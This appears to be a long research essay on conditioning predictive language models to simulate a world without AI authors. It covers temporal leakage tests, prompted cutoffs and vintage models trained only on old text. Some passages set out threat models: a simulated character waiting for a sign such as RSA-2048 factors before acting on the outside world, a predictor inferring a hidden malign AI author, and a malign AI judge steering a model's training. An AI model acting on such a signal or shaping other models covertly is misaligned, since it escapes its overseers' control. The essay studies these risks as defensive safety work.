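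*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* considers a character who wants to influence the outside world and waits for a sign that its words will reach that world, such as the factors of RSA-2048. A predictor can't calculate these factors, so if the correct ones appear, they must have come from outside the simulation. A prompt could say that the character already knows the factors, but a character who can be wrong about that may also have poor judgement about other things. The prompt could instead describe the characters as sceptical of arguments that they live in a simulation, though this makes the condition slightly less probable.

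The post says that people often discuss whether they live in a simulation but seldom act on the idea. That is reassuring about most human authors, though an improbable world would give them stronger evidence of being in a simulation than we have. AI safety researchers are a particularly difficult case because they may have read the proposals to predict their work. If a disaster had destroyed the chip factories in their world, some of them would probably recognise the scenario. Researchers in a world set before 2022 would have no such proposals to remember.

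## Does a date or historical setting in the prompt keep later knowledge out?

An early date is the simplest way to ask for an AI-free world, because it needs no invented ban or disaster. A predictor that accepted 1990 as a document's date would have little reason to expect an AI author. It should also write only what people knew in 1990, which researchers can check much more easily than its assumptions about the author. Most experiments therefore look for temporal leakage, the appearance of later knowledge in an answer that should stop at an earlier date.

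### Ways to set the date

A user can write the date into the prompt, for example as a dateline above a newspaper report. With a chat model, users usually write a prompted cutoff, which is an instruction to answer as if the model knew nothing after a given date. A dateline is evidence of when somebody wrote the text, but it isn't proof, because novelists and forgers also put old dates on new writing.

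A prompt written in a historical voice can imply a date without stating one. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) gave GPT-4o undated sets of front-page headlines from the Wall Street Journal. For headlines from the period its training data covered, the model identified the correct month and year 90% of the time and the exact day 47% of the time. A few genuine headlines from March 1995 would therefore date a prompt quite precisely.

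The same skill makes it risky to imitate writing from an earlier period. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a chief executive's remarks to investors with the names, places, numbers and dates removed. The model still identified the company as Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018. If a user in 2026 imitates the style of 1995, the text may contain similar clues to its real date.

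Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers label every training document with its true date and web address, so that a user can, for example, start a prompt with a 1995 label to ask for text from that year. They think the best version is probably one they credit to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, which puts the label between special markers at a random point in the text. With this version, a user can also put the opening marker after a passage to see which date and source the model predicts.

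Labels are better evidence than datelines only if they are reliable. Suppose one document in 20 with a 1990 dateline is a later imitation, but only one label in 10,000 is wrong. A predictor that had learned these rates would initially assign a 5% probability to the dateline being misleading and a 0.01% probability to the label being wrong. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want developers to commit to using genuine labels in training and make that commitment as obvious to the model as possible.

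Users could still write false labels in their prompts, as long as the model has learned to predict only its training data and not whatever users type. Labels also help separate research from jokes. A post called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook" could easily be an April Fools' prank, but a label with a serious website and a date other than April 1 makes that less likely.

In a small-scale study, *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) trained a model on text with the date at the start. The dates improved its recall of facts that change over time and its calibration about future changes. However, a model can remember which year a fact belongs to without ignoring everything that came later.

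Owain Evans, an AI researcher, describes a larger version, which he calls a "compartmentalized" model, in a talk on *Vintage Large Language Models*. Unlike a vintage model, it would train on all text up to 2024, including the modern internet. Every document would carry a clear date, and users would prompt the model for a particular date. Evans warns that later knowledge might contaminate its answers, and suggests using it alongside vintage models, which could pass some tasks to it.

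Hubinger and colleagues proposed labels partly because GPT-3.5 handled future dates badly. It often rejected articles with future dates, and when asked for text from the future, it tended to use "today" to mean the real present. They tentatively concluded that the model treated text about the future as fiction. They had also planned to show that a future date produced better research, but dropped the example when further tests suggested that the effect might not be real. Past dates avoid the problem of being treated as fiction because the training data contains plenty of genuine old text, but that data also includes what happened afterward.

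### What happens when users ask a model to forget

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested prompted cutoffs on three sets of questions:

- **Factual** (675 questions): the state of the world at a given date. With a cutoff in 2022, the US president should be Joe Biden.
- **Semantic** (303 words): words that gained new meanings. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should be the sound of a clock.
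- **Counterfactual** (689 questions): outcomes that depend on a later event the question doesn't mention. With a cutoff in 2018, the model should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because nobody knew that a pandemic would delay them until 2021.

For the factual and counterfactual questions, the model chose between the answer for its real cutoff and the answer for the prompted one. The instruction succeeded if it made the model switch to the answer for the prompted cutoff. For the semantic questions, the instruction succeeded if it moved the model's definition closer to the old meaning, as measured by a program that compares the meanings of sentences. This semantic test is lenient because any movement toward the old meaning counts.

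The average success rates across GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B were 82.5% on the factual questions, 70.0% on the semantic ones and only 19.2% on the counterfactual ones. The counterfactual questions most resemble the proposal, because someone who asks for research from an AI-free 1990 wants the model to work out what people would have done next without being influenced by later events, even ones the answer doesn't mention.

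Models trained to reason before answering did much better on the counterfactual questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51%, compared with 14% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17% for GPT-4o.

In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured leakage directly on four tasks. For share prices and the dates of events, they first checked that the model had learned the later fact, since it couldn't leak the fact otherwise. The table gives the leakage rate with a plain prompt, then the rate with an added explicit instruction to use nothing from after the date.

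| Task | What counts as a leak | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast a share price one year ahead | An answer within 3% of the real price | 87% → 7% | 87% → 44% | 36% → 6% |
| Date an unpredictable event, from a week before it | The exact date | 67% → 38% | 60% → 27% | 97% → 98% |
| Date an unpredictable event, from a year before it | The exact date | 12% → 4% | 28% → 2% | 86% → 72% |
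| List facts about a topic | A fact in the current Wikipedia page but not in the old one | 13% → 10% | 20% → 21% | 14% → 14% |
| List notable research papers | A paper that appeared on or after the date | 82% → 86% | 66% → 81% | 78% → 77% |

Instructions helped most with share prices and hardly at all with research papers. Liu and colleagues suggest that training text contains much more information about a paper's contents than about its publication date. No style of prompt brought any model's rate below 38% on research papers, the task closest to asking a predictor for research from a particular year. Asking the model to check and redo its own answer worked best for the dates of events, cutting Gemini's rate from 97% to 20% for dates a week away.

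A model can also leak little and still give useless answers. The instruction that reduced GPT-4o's leaks on share prices to 7% also raised the average gap between its forecasts and human analysts' from $72 to $491. With the same instruction, Gemini leaked about as little, and its average gap was at most $85. A predictor of people in the past needs to give the estimates they would plausibly have given, rather than just avoid the true answer.

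*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used an expanded version of the questions about events and found that newer models still leak. With a cutoff one day before the event, GPT-5.4 leaked 50% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 44%. With a cutoff 30 days before, the rates were 7%, 5% and 41%. Stronger models have appeared since, but capability alone may not solve the problem, because Liu and colleagues found that better recall went with more leakage.

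"Use only information available before May 1, 2009" also produced fewer leaks than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and instructions worked better before the question than after it. This is a difficulty for the proposal because a genuine 2009 newspaper establishes a setting, like the weaker wording, and contains no instruction to ignore the 2010s. Adding such an instruction would make it obvious that a present-day user wrote the prompt.

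### Leaks that leave no trace

A model can use later knowledge without mentioning it. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this by giving nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments and telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. The outcomes of 201 questions came before every model's real knowledge cutoff, so the models had probably seen the answers and had to simulate ignorance. The other outcomes came after every model's cutoff, so the models did not know them.

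The measure was the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the probability the model gives and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the instruction worked perfectly, a model should score about the same on both sets of questions.

The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between scores on outcomes the model knew and scores on outcomes it didn't. For example, if a model scored 0.10 on known outcomes and 0.24 on unknown ones, perfect forgetting would raise the first score to 0.24, while closing 48% of the gap would raise it to about 0.17. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because training data covers elections and wars so heavily.

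Human forecasters scored almost the same on both sets of questions, 0.232 and 0.243, which suggests that the later questions weren't much harder. Li, Wang and colleagues also compared two models on questions about the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. The two did about equally well on events that neither model's training data covered.

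The 52% figure is still rough. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) warns that scores before and after a cutoff differ partly because the information legitimately available to a model depends on how far an event is from its cutoff. The models here could use news from 2023 and 2024 even on the questions whose answers they hadn't learned. A model whose training data really ended in January 2023 might have done worse on those questions too.

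Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal the leaks. When the models reasoned before answering under the cutoff, an automated check found no reference to later events in over 98% of the reasoning, but the gap remained. It was larger for models trained with reinforcement learning to reason (0.097, compared with 0.067 for the others), even though their reasoning referred to later events slightly less often. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was asked to forecast whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. It wrote that past conflicts suggested a chance of about 10–20%, then answered 4%. It might have lowered the estimate after considering that particular war, or because it knew what had happened.

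This result can be consistent with the finding that reasoning helps with counterfactual questions, because the two experiments measured different things. Gao and colleagues counted how often the model switched to the answer appropriate for the date. A reasoning model that knows the Olympics took place in 2021 can still work out that somebody in 2018 would expect them in 2020. Li, Wang and colleagues measured the accuracy of a probability, and later knowledge can improve that accuracy without appearing in the reasoning.

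Later knowledge can also affect a model's judgements. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a 2007 article about the housing market. A model trained only on text from before the 2008 financial crisis may rate the article as optimistic, while one trained on accounts of the crisis may rate it as negative. When a model predicts research, the same effect could make the simulated author choose the line of work that later succeeded, even if the text contains no anachronistic words.

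### Could anybody tell if the model had forgotten?

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that a model's answers alone can never show that a prompted cutoff has worked. They first tested GPT-4o's recall of the monthly US unemployment rate, and its figures were off by only 0.03 percentage points on average. They then gave it a false cutoff at the end of 2010, asked for economic growth in each quarter, and counted how often it correctly placed growth above or below 2.5%.

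When only the system message (the developer's standing instructions) contained the cutoff, the model was correct for 98% of the quarters from 2011 onwards. Its accuracy for quarters after its real knowledge cutoff was 40%. When the user's message repeated the restriction, the model refused to answer for 38 of 51 quarters and was correct for 69% of the rest. An economist in 2010 would have made a forecast, though refusing is reasonable for an assistant following instructions.

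Even the lower accuracy doesn't show that the model forgot anything. The user wants the answer the model would have given if the same training had used only text up to a certain date, but sees only what the fully trained model answers when an instruction is added to the question. A correct answer may have been forecast without later knowledge or remembered, and a wrong one may be a real forecasting error or an imitation of one. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that the observed answers are therefore consistent with any answer a model trained only on the earlier text might have given.

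Fine-tuning a model to forget has the same problem unless somebody examines the model's internals, because the training may keep the knowledge out of its answers without removing it. The proof covers what someone can establish from a model's answers without further assumptions, so it doesn't show that every prompted cutoff fails. Developers could get direct evidence by training a vintage model in the same way and comparing the two models.

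*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a more limited check of a model's stated reasons. The check splits these reasons into separate claims, finds when each became public, and estimates how much each contributed to the prediction. This could show whether an obvious leak affected the prediction, but it would miss knowledge the model used without mentioning it.

### Better prompts and more training

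Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve prompted cutoffs by having the model write a short statement before its answer. In "self-recall", the model restates its cutoff. In "question-recall", it gives relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their years. They reused Gao and colleagues' counterfactual questions with a stricter measure that requires the correct answer for the date, not just a different one.

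Self-recall followed by question-recall raised the success rate from 39% to 59% for Llama-3.3-70B, from 51% to 66% for GPT-4o and from 62% to 70% for gpt-oss-120b. This eliminated 22% to 32% of the failures. Asking GPT-4o in general terms to think step by step lowered its rate to 25%, possibly because the extra reasoning brought later events into the answer.

On the original, looser measure, GPT-4o succeeded 57% of the time in Asai and colleagues' experiment before they added any recall, but 14% of the time with the same prompt in Gao and colleagues'. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff, but it isn't clear whether that explains such a large difference. Comparisons within each study are more informative than the absolute rates.

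They also built a test from 900 wars, battles and other events since the thirteenth century. The model must say whether an event has ever occurred, given a cutoff between zero and nine years before the year of the event. The combined prompts raised Llama-3.3-70B's average success rate from 72% to 90%. However, the correct answer is always "no", so a model that answered "no" every time would score 100%.

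Further training can reduce leakage much more on narrow tasks than on Wikipedia-style text. Ding and colleagues trained two small Qwen models to criticise answers. Given a question, a cutoff and a proposed answer, the model had to identify any fact from after the cutoff and decide whether the answer was acceptable. After this training, the smaller model leaked later knowledge in 0.8% of its own answers to questions about events, down from 77%. On Wikipedia-style text, its rate fell only from 22% to 14%. Long documents are more like the Wikipedia-style text, and one leaked fact can affect everything after it.

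*TEMPO* (2026) reports a similar gain from another training method, which reduced leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7% across six model-task combinations. Letting a model search for documents from before the cutoff often increased leakage, because later material got past the date filters.

Other researchers have tried to change the year that a model treats as the present. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured that year by asking models for it and by having them continue phrases such as "In 1960 there". A past-tense verb such as "was" implies that 1960 is over, while "is" or "will" implies that it isn't. The first year for which the past tense becomes less likely is the model's implied present. In 13 base models, it was within ten months of the end of the training data on average.

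In 94.6% of cases, putting a different year in the prompt changed the year that models stated, but it changed the year implied by their grammar in only 1.7%. Fine-tuning on text with shifted years moved the implied year to the target in one of eight models. Editing the parameters directly brought the implied year to within six years of the target but hardly changed the stated one. *Set the Clock* (2024) had earlier noted that prompting leaves a model's internal state of time unchanged.

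A model can therefore output that the year is 1990 while still using verb tenses as if it were the 2020s. But naming a year is a weak way to condition a predictor. A more relevant test would be to give a base model several pages of genuine text from 1960, followed by "In 1965 there", and see whether it continues with "will".

### Leaked facts and AI authors

These experiments measure whether later facts appear in the answer. The proposal also requires that the predicted author not be an AI, and a model can meet either requirement without meeting the other. A leakage test would reject a model that imitated a human novelist of 2015 whose story about 1930 contained a phrase from the 1980s, even though that author is harmless. It would accept a model that imitated an AI writing perfect 1930s physics with no later facts.

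Leaked human knowledge matters for safety mainly because it suggests that the model isn't fully conditioning on the date. If the prompt is dated 1930, the model may instead be predicting a modern author who is imitating that period, and that author could be an AI. The knowledge itself isn't dangerous. A predicted physicist of 1930 who knew the discoveries of the next fifty years would be more useful than one who didn't.

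A leak can also make an AI author more likely, because a predictor uses its own earlier words as evidence about who is writing. Suppose a predictor given a prompt dated 1990 assigns a 1% chance to a modern author, and a 50% chance that a modern author is an AI. It then writes a phrase that is 1,000 times as common in modern text as in text from 1990, whether the modern author is a human or an AI. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a modern author rises to 91% and the chance of an AI author rises from 0.5% to about 45%, so one slip early in a long document could undo the condition.

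Even a perfect score on these tests would show only that an AI can answer without using knowledge from after a given date, not that it is predicting a human. Nearly all the models tested were assistants answering a user, and Gao and colleagues instructed theirs to act as an AI with an earlier cutoff.

A date in the prompt may keep out AI authorship better than it keeps out later facts. Leakage is usually worst for events just after the cutoff, and capable AI authors appeared decades after a date such as 1990. A model could also learn the single rule that old documents have human authors, without suppressing thousands of separate facts.

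But the authorship of a text may affect the answer without being mentioned, like the pandemic in the Olympics question, and models were worst at ignoring that kind of influence. The grammar results also show that a model can accept a stated date without adjusting everything that should depend on it. In Desai and colleagues' tests, dates hardly affected leading models' judgments of authorship, so style may matter much more. A date alone therefore seems a poor way to exclude AI authors, and a long passage of genuine text from the period should be safer.

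None of the experiments tested the stronger design, a large base model trained with genuine labels on every document. Hubinger and colleagues' randomly placed labels would allow a direct test. Researchers could give such a model a label from 1990, have it write several pages, then insert another opening marker and see which date and source it assigns to its own text. They could repeat this with prompts for increasingly impressive research. If the model began assigning its text to 2026, or to a website that publishes AI writing, they would know roughly how much they could ask for before the 1990 label stopped working.

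## Does training only on old text solve the problem?

A language model trained only on text from before 1931 can't leak facts about the Second World War, because it never learned them, so users don't have to tell it to ignore the war. Kocur (2026), who trained models on old Polish text for *Wieszcz-XIX*, writes that such a model "has no posterior knowledge to suppress". Training only on old text also removes Lopez-Lira and colleagues' doubt about whether a model has forgotten something or is only imitating ignorance.

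Training on old text should also make a model assign little probability to an AI having written a document. A predictor's prior for powerful AI comes from its training data, and text from before 1931 contains no news of AI systems and no documents written by one. In a transcript posted to *Talkie*, a Hacker News discussion of a vintage model with that name, a user asked what the future held for computers. The model predicted steady office work, probably from ten to six, using "computer" in its 1930 sense of a person who did calculations for a living.

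A model trained only on old text also hasn't read any prompts, so it shouldn't recognise an invented newspaper as one. The model could still notice that the newspaper was fake, but it would probably take the newspaper for a hoax or a story, and so imitate a human author.

One drawback is that a vintage model probably treats its period as the present, since van Adrichem and colleagues found that base models tend to place the present near the end of their training data. According to Landymore's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey*, David Duvenaud, one of Talkie's developers, says the model isn't yet smart enough to work out its own cutoff. In principle this mistake could bring back self-fulfilling predictions, but a model trained on no text about predictors has no basis for predicting that anybody will act on its forecasts, though a much more capable vintage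 model might work out what it is.

### Evans's proposal

Owain Evans proposed vintage models mainly to test how well AI can forecast and invent. A model trained on text up to 2019 could forecast the next five years, and researchers could score its forecasts immediately because they already know what happened. One trained on text up to 1989 could try to reinvent the web or quantum computing. The main obstacle is the amount of text required. *Vintage Large Language Models* estimates that a model might need 50 trillion words.

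Evans thinks the shortage of old text is less serious for scientific work than it sounds, because much of the best material survives from 1990, 1950 and even 1900. The missing material is mostly casual writing of the kind people now post online and practical knowledge that the engineers of 1800 never wrote down. Pictures of old machines and buildings could partly replace that unwritten knowledge.

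Synthetic data could fill more of the gap. Developers would train a weak model on clean text from before 1900, then use it to rewrite real documents from the period, keeping the content but changing the wording and order. They would train a stronger model on this enlarged collection. A modern model would probably write better paraphrases, but unlike the weak model, it could add facts from after 1900.

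This method keeps out later facts by using AI-written text. The weak model only imitates people of its period, so its text isn't dangerous. But language models have recognisable writing habits, and a capable predictor might learn from the rewrites that some of its documents have a different kind of author. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models represent the past, includes a score for how human their writing seems. None of the models it tested, including Talkie, fully avoided a style that language models share. Developers could reduce the risk by labelling every rewrite, so that users can ask the predictor for text by the original authors.

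Evans also suggests saving money through chronological training. Developers usually mix documents of all dates, but here the model would train on older text first, and developers would copy it when it reached, say, the end of 2021. One copy would make further passes over the old text to become the vintage model, while the other would train on text from 2022 to 2024 to become an ordinary one. The two would share most of the training cost, which Evans put at upwards of $200 million for a leading model. Evans expects this method to produce slightly worse models, because the character of the data changes during training. To help someone who wants to condition on an AI-free world, developers could also save copies at many dates and decide later which one is safe enough.

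### The models so far

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) announced Talkie in April in *Introducing talkie*. It is the largest vintage model they know of, with 13 billion parameters, and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to then are in the public domain in the United States, not for safety reasons.

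Levine and colleagues also trained a second model on modern web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. Talkie did worse than this model on average in standard tests, but removing questions that would be anachronistic in 1930 shrank the gap by roughly half. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor transcriptions and the subjects covered by old text explain the rest of the gap. These results are fairly encouraging, because about half of the gap came from questions about a world that an AI-free predictor isn't supposed to know about.

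They also tested whether models trained on text from before digital computers could learn to program. They showed the models a few example Python functions, then gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, though they slowly improved with size. Every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best-known case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

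Talkie is a weak forecaster. Levine and colleagues gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how surprising the text was to the model, using its loss in bits per byte. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Landymore describes a user's test in which Talkie predicted another world war in 1936, which was a fair guess, and that the sun would have stopped shining by 1999.

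The developers hoped to release a larger model, at the level of GPT-3, in the summer of 2026, but it doesn't seem to have appeared. In September, Levine and colleagues still listed it as a plan on their page, and *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) still counted Talkie among the largest models of its kind. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022.

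TypewriterLM, released in June 2026, was trained on text that stops at 1913. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Language Model from 1913*. The model has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained for about 2.6 passes over 54 billion tokens, almost 98% of which come from books in Harvard's library. To test the cutoff, they used 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. TypewriterLM's average surprisal, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 1.24 bits per byte for events before the cutoff to 1.60 for later ones. The surprisal of a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, was about the same throughout the period.

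Luo and colleagues also found that ordinary benchmarks understate the ability of vintage models because the tests are written in modern language. In one test, a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene from four options. Talkie scored 49.8%, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model, scored 65.9%. Luo and colleagues then removed the scenes that needed modern knowledge and had Claude rewrite some of the rest in the prose of the 1800s, so that baking cookies became baking biscuits at the hearth. On the rewritten scenes, Talkie scored 52.3% and Qwen3-4B scored 54.0%. But Talkie is more than three times the size of Qwen3-4B, which is itself tiny by the standards of 2026.

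Several smaller projects have tried other dates and languages. Economic historians built Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Kocur trained the Polish models from scratch for about $104. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a classical Chinese model whose training text is meant to stop at the First Opium War. Finance researchers have built models with a cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, the largest with 4 billion parameters.

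| Model | Parameters | Text | Intended cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens, English | 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, English | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913 to 1946 |
| Lüshi-1840 | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters, Chinese | 1840 |
| Wieszcz-XIX | up to 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens, Polish | 1918 |

### How later text gets in

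None of these collections is completely free of text written after its cutoff date. When a user asked Talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed laws from the New Deal. It also had some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had trained a classifier to find and remove anachronistic documents, but some got through.

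Later text often gets into the training data because it has the wrong date. Library catalogues often date a journal by the year it began, so a volume from decades later can pass a date filter. TypewriterLM could state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, which Luo and colleagues traced to a series on American mineral resources that started in 1882. An earlier version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because its training data included later volumes of the Journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

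Liu's first attempt shows how badly dating texts can go wrong. The Chinese collections had no publication dates, so Liu assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting collection contained very little from after 1644 but included some twentieth-century material. When given the emperors' reign names up to the one current in 1840, the model supplied the next one, which began in 1851. Liu then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 date most of the books from their titles, categories and opening characters. A later check still found at least four books from after the cutoff.

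Old books can also contain new writing. Publishers add introductions and footnotes to reprints, and libraries add stamps and catalogue notes to scans. Liu found a medical classic that still had 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. To find later text, Kocur searched for words such as "gestapo" and for spellings that became standard only in 1918. A later date in a text doesn't prove that the text was written later. For example, a 1908 loan agreement mentioned 1968 because the last payment was due then. Kocur estimates that between 0.04% and 0.38% of the final Polish collection is later text, and all the certain cases are later translations.

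Even a small percentage of modern text can give a model a lot to learn from. If one token in a thousand of Talkie's training text were modern, that would be 260 million tokens, or 2,600 books of 100,000 tokens each.

Text from 1930 wasn't published digitally, so software has to transcribe it from scanned pages, which can introduce errors or modern information. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on older software's transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer software based on AI models is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts that aren't on the page. Levine and colleagues are therefore building their own transcription system for old text.

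Archives carry a subtler trace of the future, which Evans calls its "shadow", because people keep what later turns out to matter to them. Suppose a library kept all the letters of a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize and threw away a rival's. A model trained on the library would overestimate how seriously people took the winner's theory at the time, even if every letter had the right date and no footnotes.

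A very capable predictor could also infer from transcription errors that the present is later than its newest book. One scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* begins "J)ecause of the great Lion", which no typesetter would have produced. The predictor could conclude from such errors that machines had transcribed its library. The scanning and transcription are part of the predictor's camera, and they date from the 2020s. The Chinese texts have a similar problem, since twentieth-century editors added all their punctuation. Current vintage models are probably much too weak to make these inferences.

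To test how much the models had learned from leaks, Luo and colleagues asked them about 1,744 events that a modern model could answer questions about. Under the more lenient of two scoring rules, an answer counted as correct if it included at least one correct detail that wasn't in the question. One chat version of TypewriterLM gave such answers for 20.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.6% of events after it. For Talkie's chat version, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%.

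These rates are low partly because the models have poor recall. If TypewriterLM recalled leaked events as often as events from before its cutoff, dividing 0.6% by 20.3% would imply that about 3% of the later events were in its training text. The same calculation gives about 2% for Talkie. The true shares could be higher, since a model is less likely to recall an event mentioned in one footnote than a war covered in hundreds of books, or lower, if some correct answers were lucky guesses. Luo and colleagues expect leakage to become a bigger problem as vintage models grow.

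Most of these leaks hardly matter for keeping out AI authors. Leaked text about the United Nations doesn't make a predictor more likely to imitate a malign AI. The dangerous leaks are recent ones, such as a preface that discusses chatbots or was written by one, and they should be a small part of the total. But developers can't judge this from tests about presidents and treaties. They would have to search the collection for text about AI, which none of these projects reports doing.

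### Chat training brings a modern AI back

A base model only continues documents, so developers have to train a vintage model further before people can talk to it. Ordinary sample conversations would teach it modern facts and a modern idea of an assistant. Levine and colleagues instead built their first question-and-answer examples from books with a regular structure, including etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias.

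Levine and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge Talkie's replies to many invented requests, and trained Talkie to give more of the kinds of reply that Claude preferred. Claude's average rating of how well Talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. In the last stage, they trained Talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this inevitably made its behaviour less faithful to the period. After the training, an earlier, smaller version of Talkie replied in listicles.

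In Korbak and colleagues' formula, which describes the effect at least for idealised training, the old text supplies the prior and Claude's preferences supply the reward. Replies that a writer of 1930 would never give remain improbable, but among the replies such a writer might give, training favours those that a 2026 AI prefers. Here, the only harm was presumably that the model picked up some bullet points. But if a future developer used a far more capable, malign AI as the judge, that AI could use the training to shape a predictor that was meant to be free of its influence.

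Luo and colleagues kept a stricter separation. Every answer in their main training set could contain only words from a particular passage written before 1914, plus a short list of common words such as "the". A program rejected any answer that broke this rule. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and human reviewers checked them. A version of TypewriterLM trained on those examples then wrote questions for almost 288,000 more answers, and another language model discarded the incoherent ones. Modern AI still influenced the questions and the choice of examples, but it didn't write the answers.

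The resulting models followed instructions about as well as GPT-1900, a smaller vintage model trained on answers that a modern AI had written freely. So developers can remove most of the modern influence without losing much of the model's ability to follow instructions. Levine and colleagues hope to eventually use vintage base models as the judges.

The proposal could avoid the problem entirely by using the base model and writing prompts as the beginnings of documents, though this takes more skill. Before chat training, Talkie gave the correct year and a further detail for only 2.9% of the events in its period, compared with 34.5% afterwards. Much of that difference probably comes from the format, because a base model has not been trained to answer questions. Prompting it with a passage from a real encyclopedia might draw out the same knowledge.

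### Thinking machines in old books

Some old text describes artificial minds. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a country has destroyed its advanced machines because a scholar argued that they would evolve until they ruled people. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), manufactured workers called robots rise up and kill almost everybody. Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* (1726) describes a writing machine, a frame of wooden blocks that lets an ignorant person write books on philosophy and mathematics. Talkie's training text could include all three.

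A vintage model can therefore represent a malign machine, but it should assign only a tiny prior probability to a machine having written a scientific paper, because readers knew that *R.U.R.* was a play and that Swift was joking. That probability should still be above zero, so a sufficiently improbable prompt could raise it. Prompts like Patient Research face another problem, because a model trained up to 1930 might well classify a report that humanity had banned thinking machines as an imitation of Butler's *Erewhon*.

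A predictor trained only on old text would more likely treat an impossibly good document as the work of a superhuman author other than an AI. Old text includes many books that believers attributed to gods, angels or the dead, so the predictor might continue a prompt for a miraculous proof as a revelation. Its output would then be the kind of text that humans have written in the voice of spirits, which is much safer than a superintelligence's output but unlikely to contain a correct proof.

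Nobody has tested any of this directly, because researchers built these models to study history, language and forecasting. Yakura and colleagues, for example, had 240 people talk to either Talkie or GPT-5.5. Those who talked to Talkie became less inclined to think people in the past were more moral than people today. The cutoff tests measure a vintage model's knowledge of later events, but none measures which author the model infers for a text.

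The closest evidence comes from asking models "Who are you?" Qwen3-8B, a modern chat model, normally answers that it is a large language model. Talkie normally answers as a person of its time, according to *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that records how such answers change when researchers alter single neurons. Breen's *Who does Talkie say it is?* also describes Talkie's normal answers as historical people and professions. So even the version trained on conversations with Claude answers as a human. The proposal needs this behavior, but the evidence comes from very few questions, and a model that has no information about chatbots could hardly identify itself as one.

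Talkie and its twin would allow a better experiment. Researchers could give both base models the same scientific papers from the 1920s, followed by increasingly brilliant results, and compare the probabilities they assign to human and machine authors. If the twin began to favour a machine author and Talkie didn't, that would support the central claim for vintage models. The comparison would be imperfect because the twin's text is also cleaner and covers different subjects. Yakura and colleagues point out that no available model differs from a vintage one only in its cutoff. Liu came closer by using the same method to build three small models that differed mainly in how late their Chinese sources ran.

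### Which year to stop at

A model trained only on text up to 1930 is safer than one trained on text up to just before chatbots, but much less capable. The difference in safety can be large because the model's prior for a hidden AI limits how surprising a condition can be before a hidden AI becomes the more likely explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this prior is one in a million for a model trained up to 1930 and one in a thousand for a model trained up to 2021. Users add a condition that had a one in 10,000 chance of arising without a hidden AI, and that a hidden AI would be certain to stage. The probability that the predicted world has no hidden AI is then still 99% for the 1930 model, but only 9% for the 2021 model.

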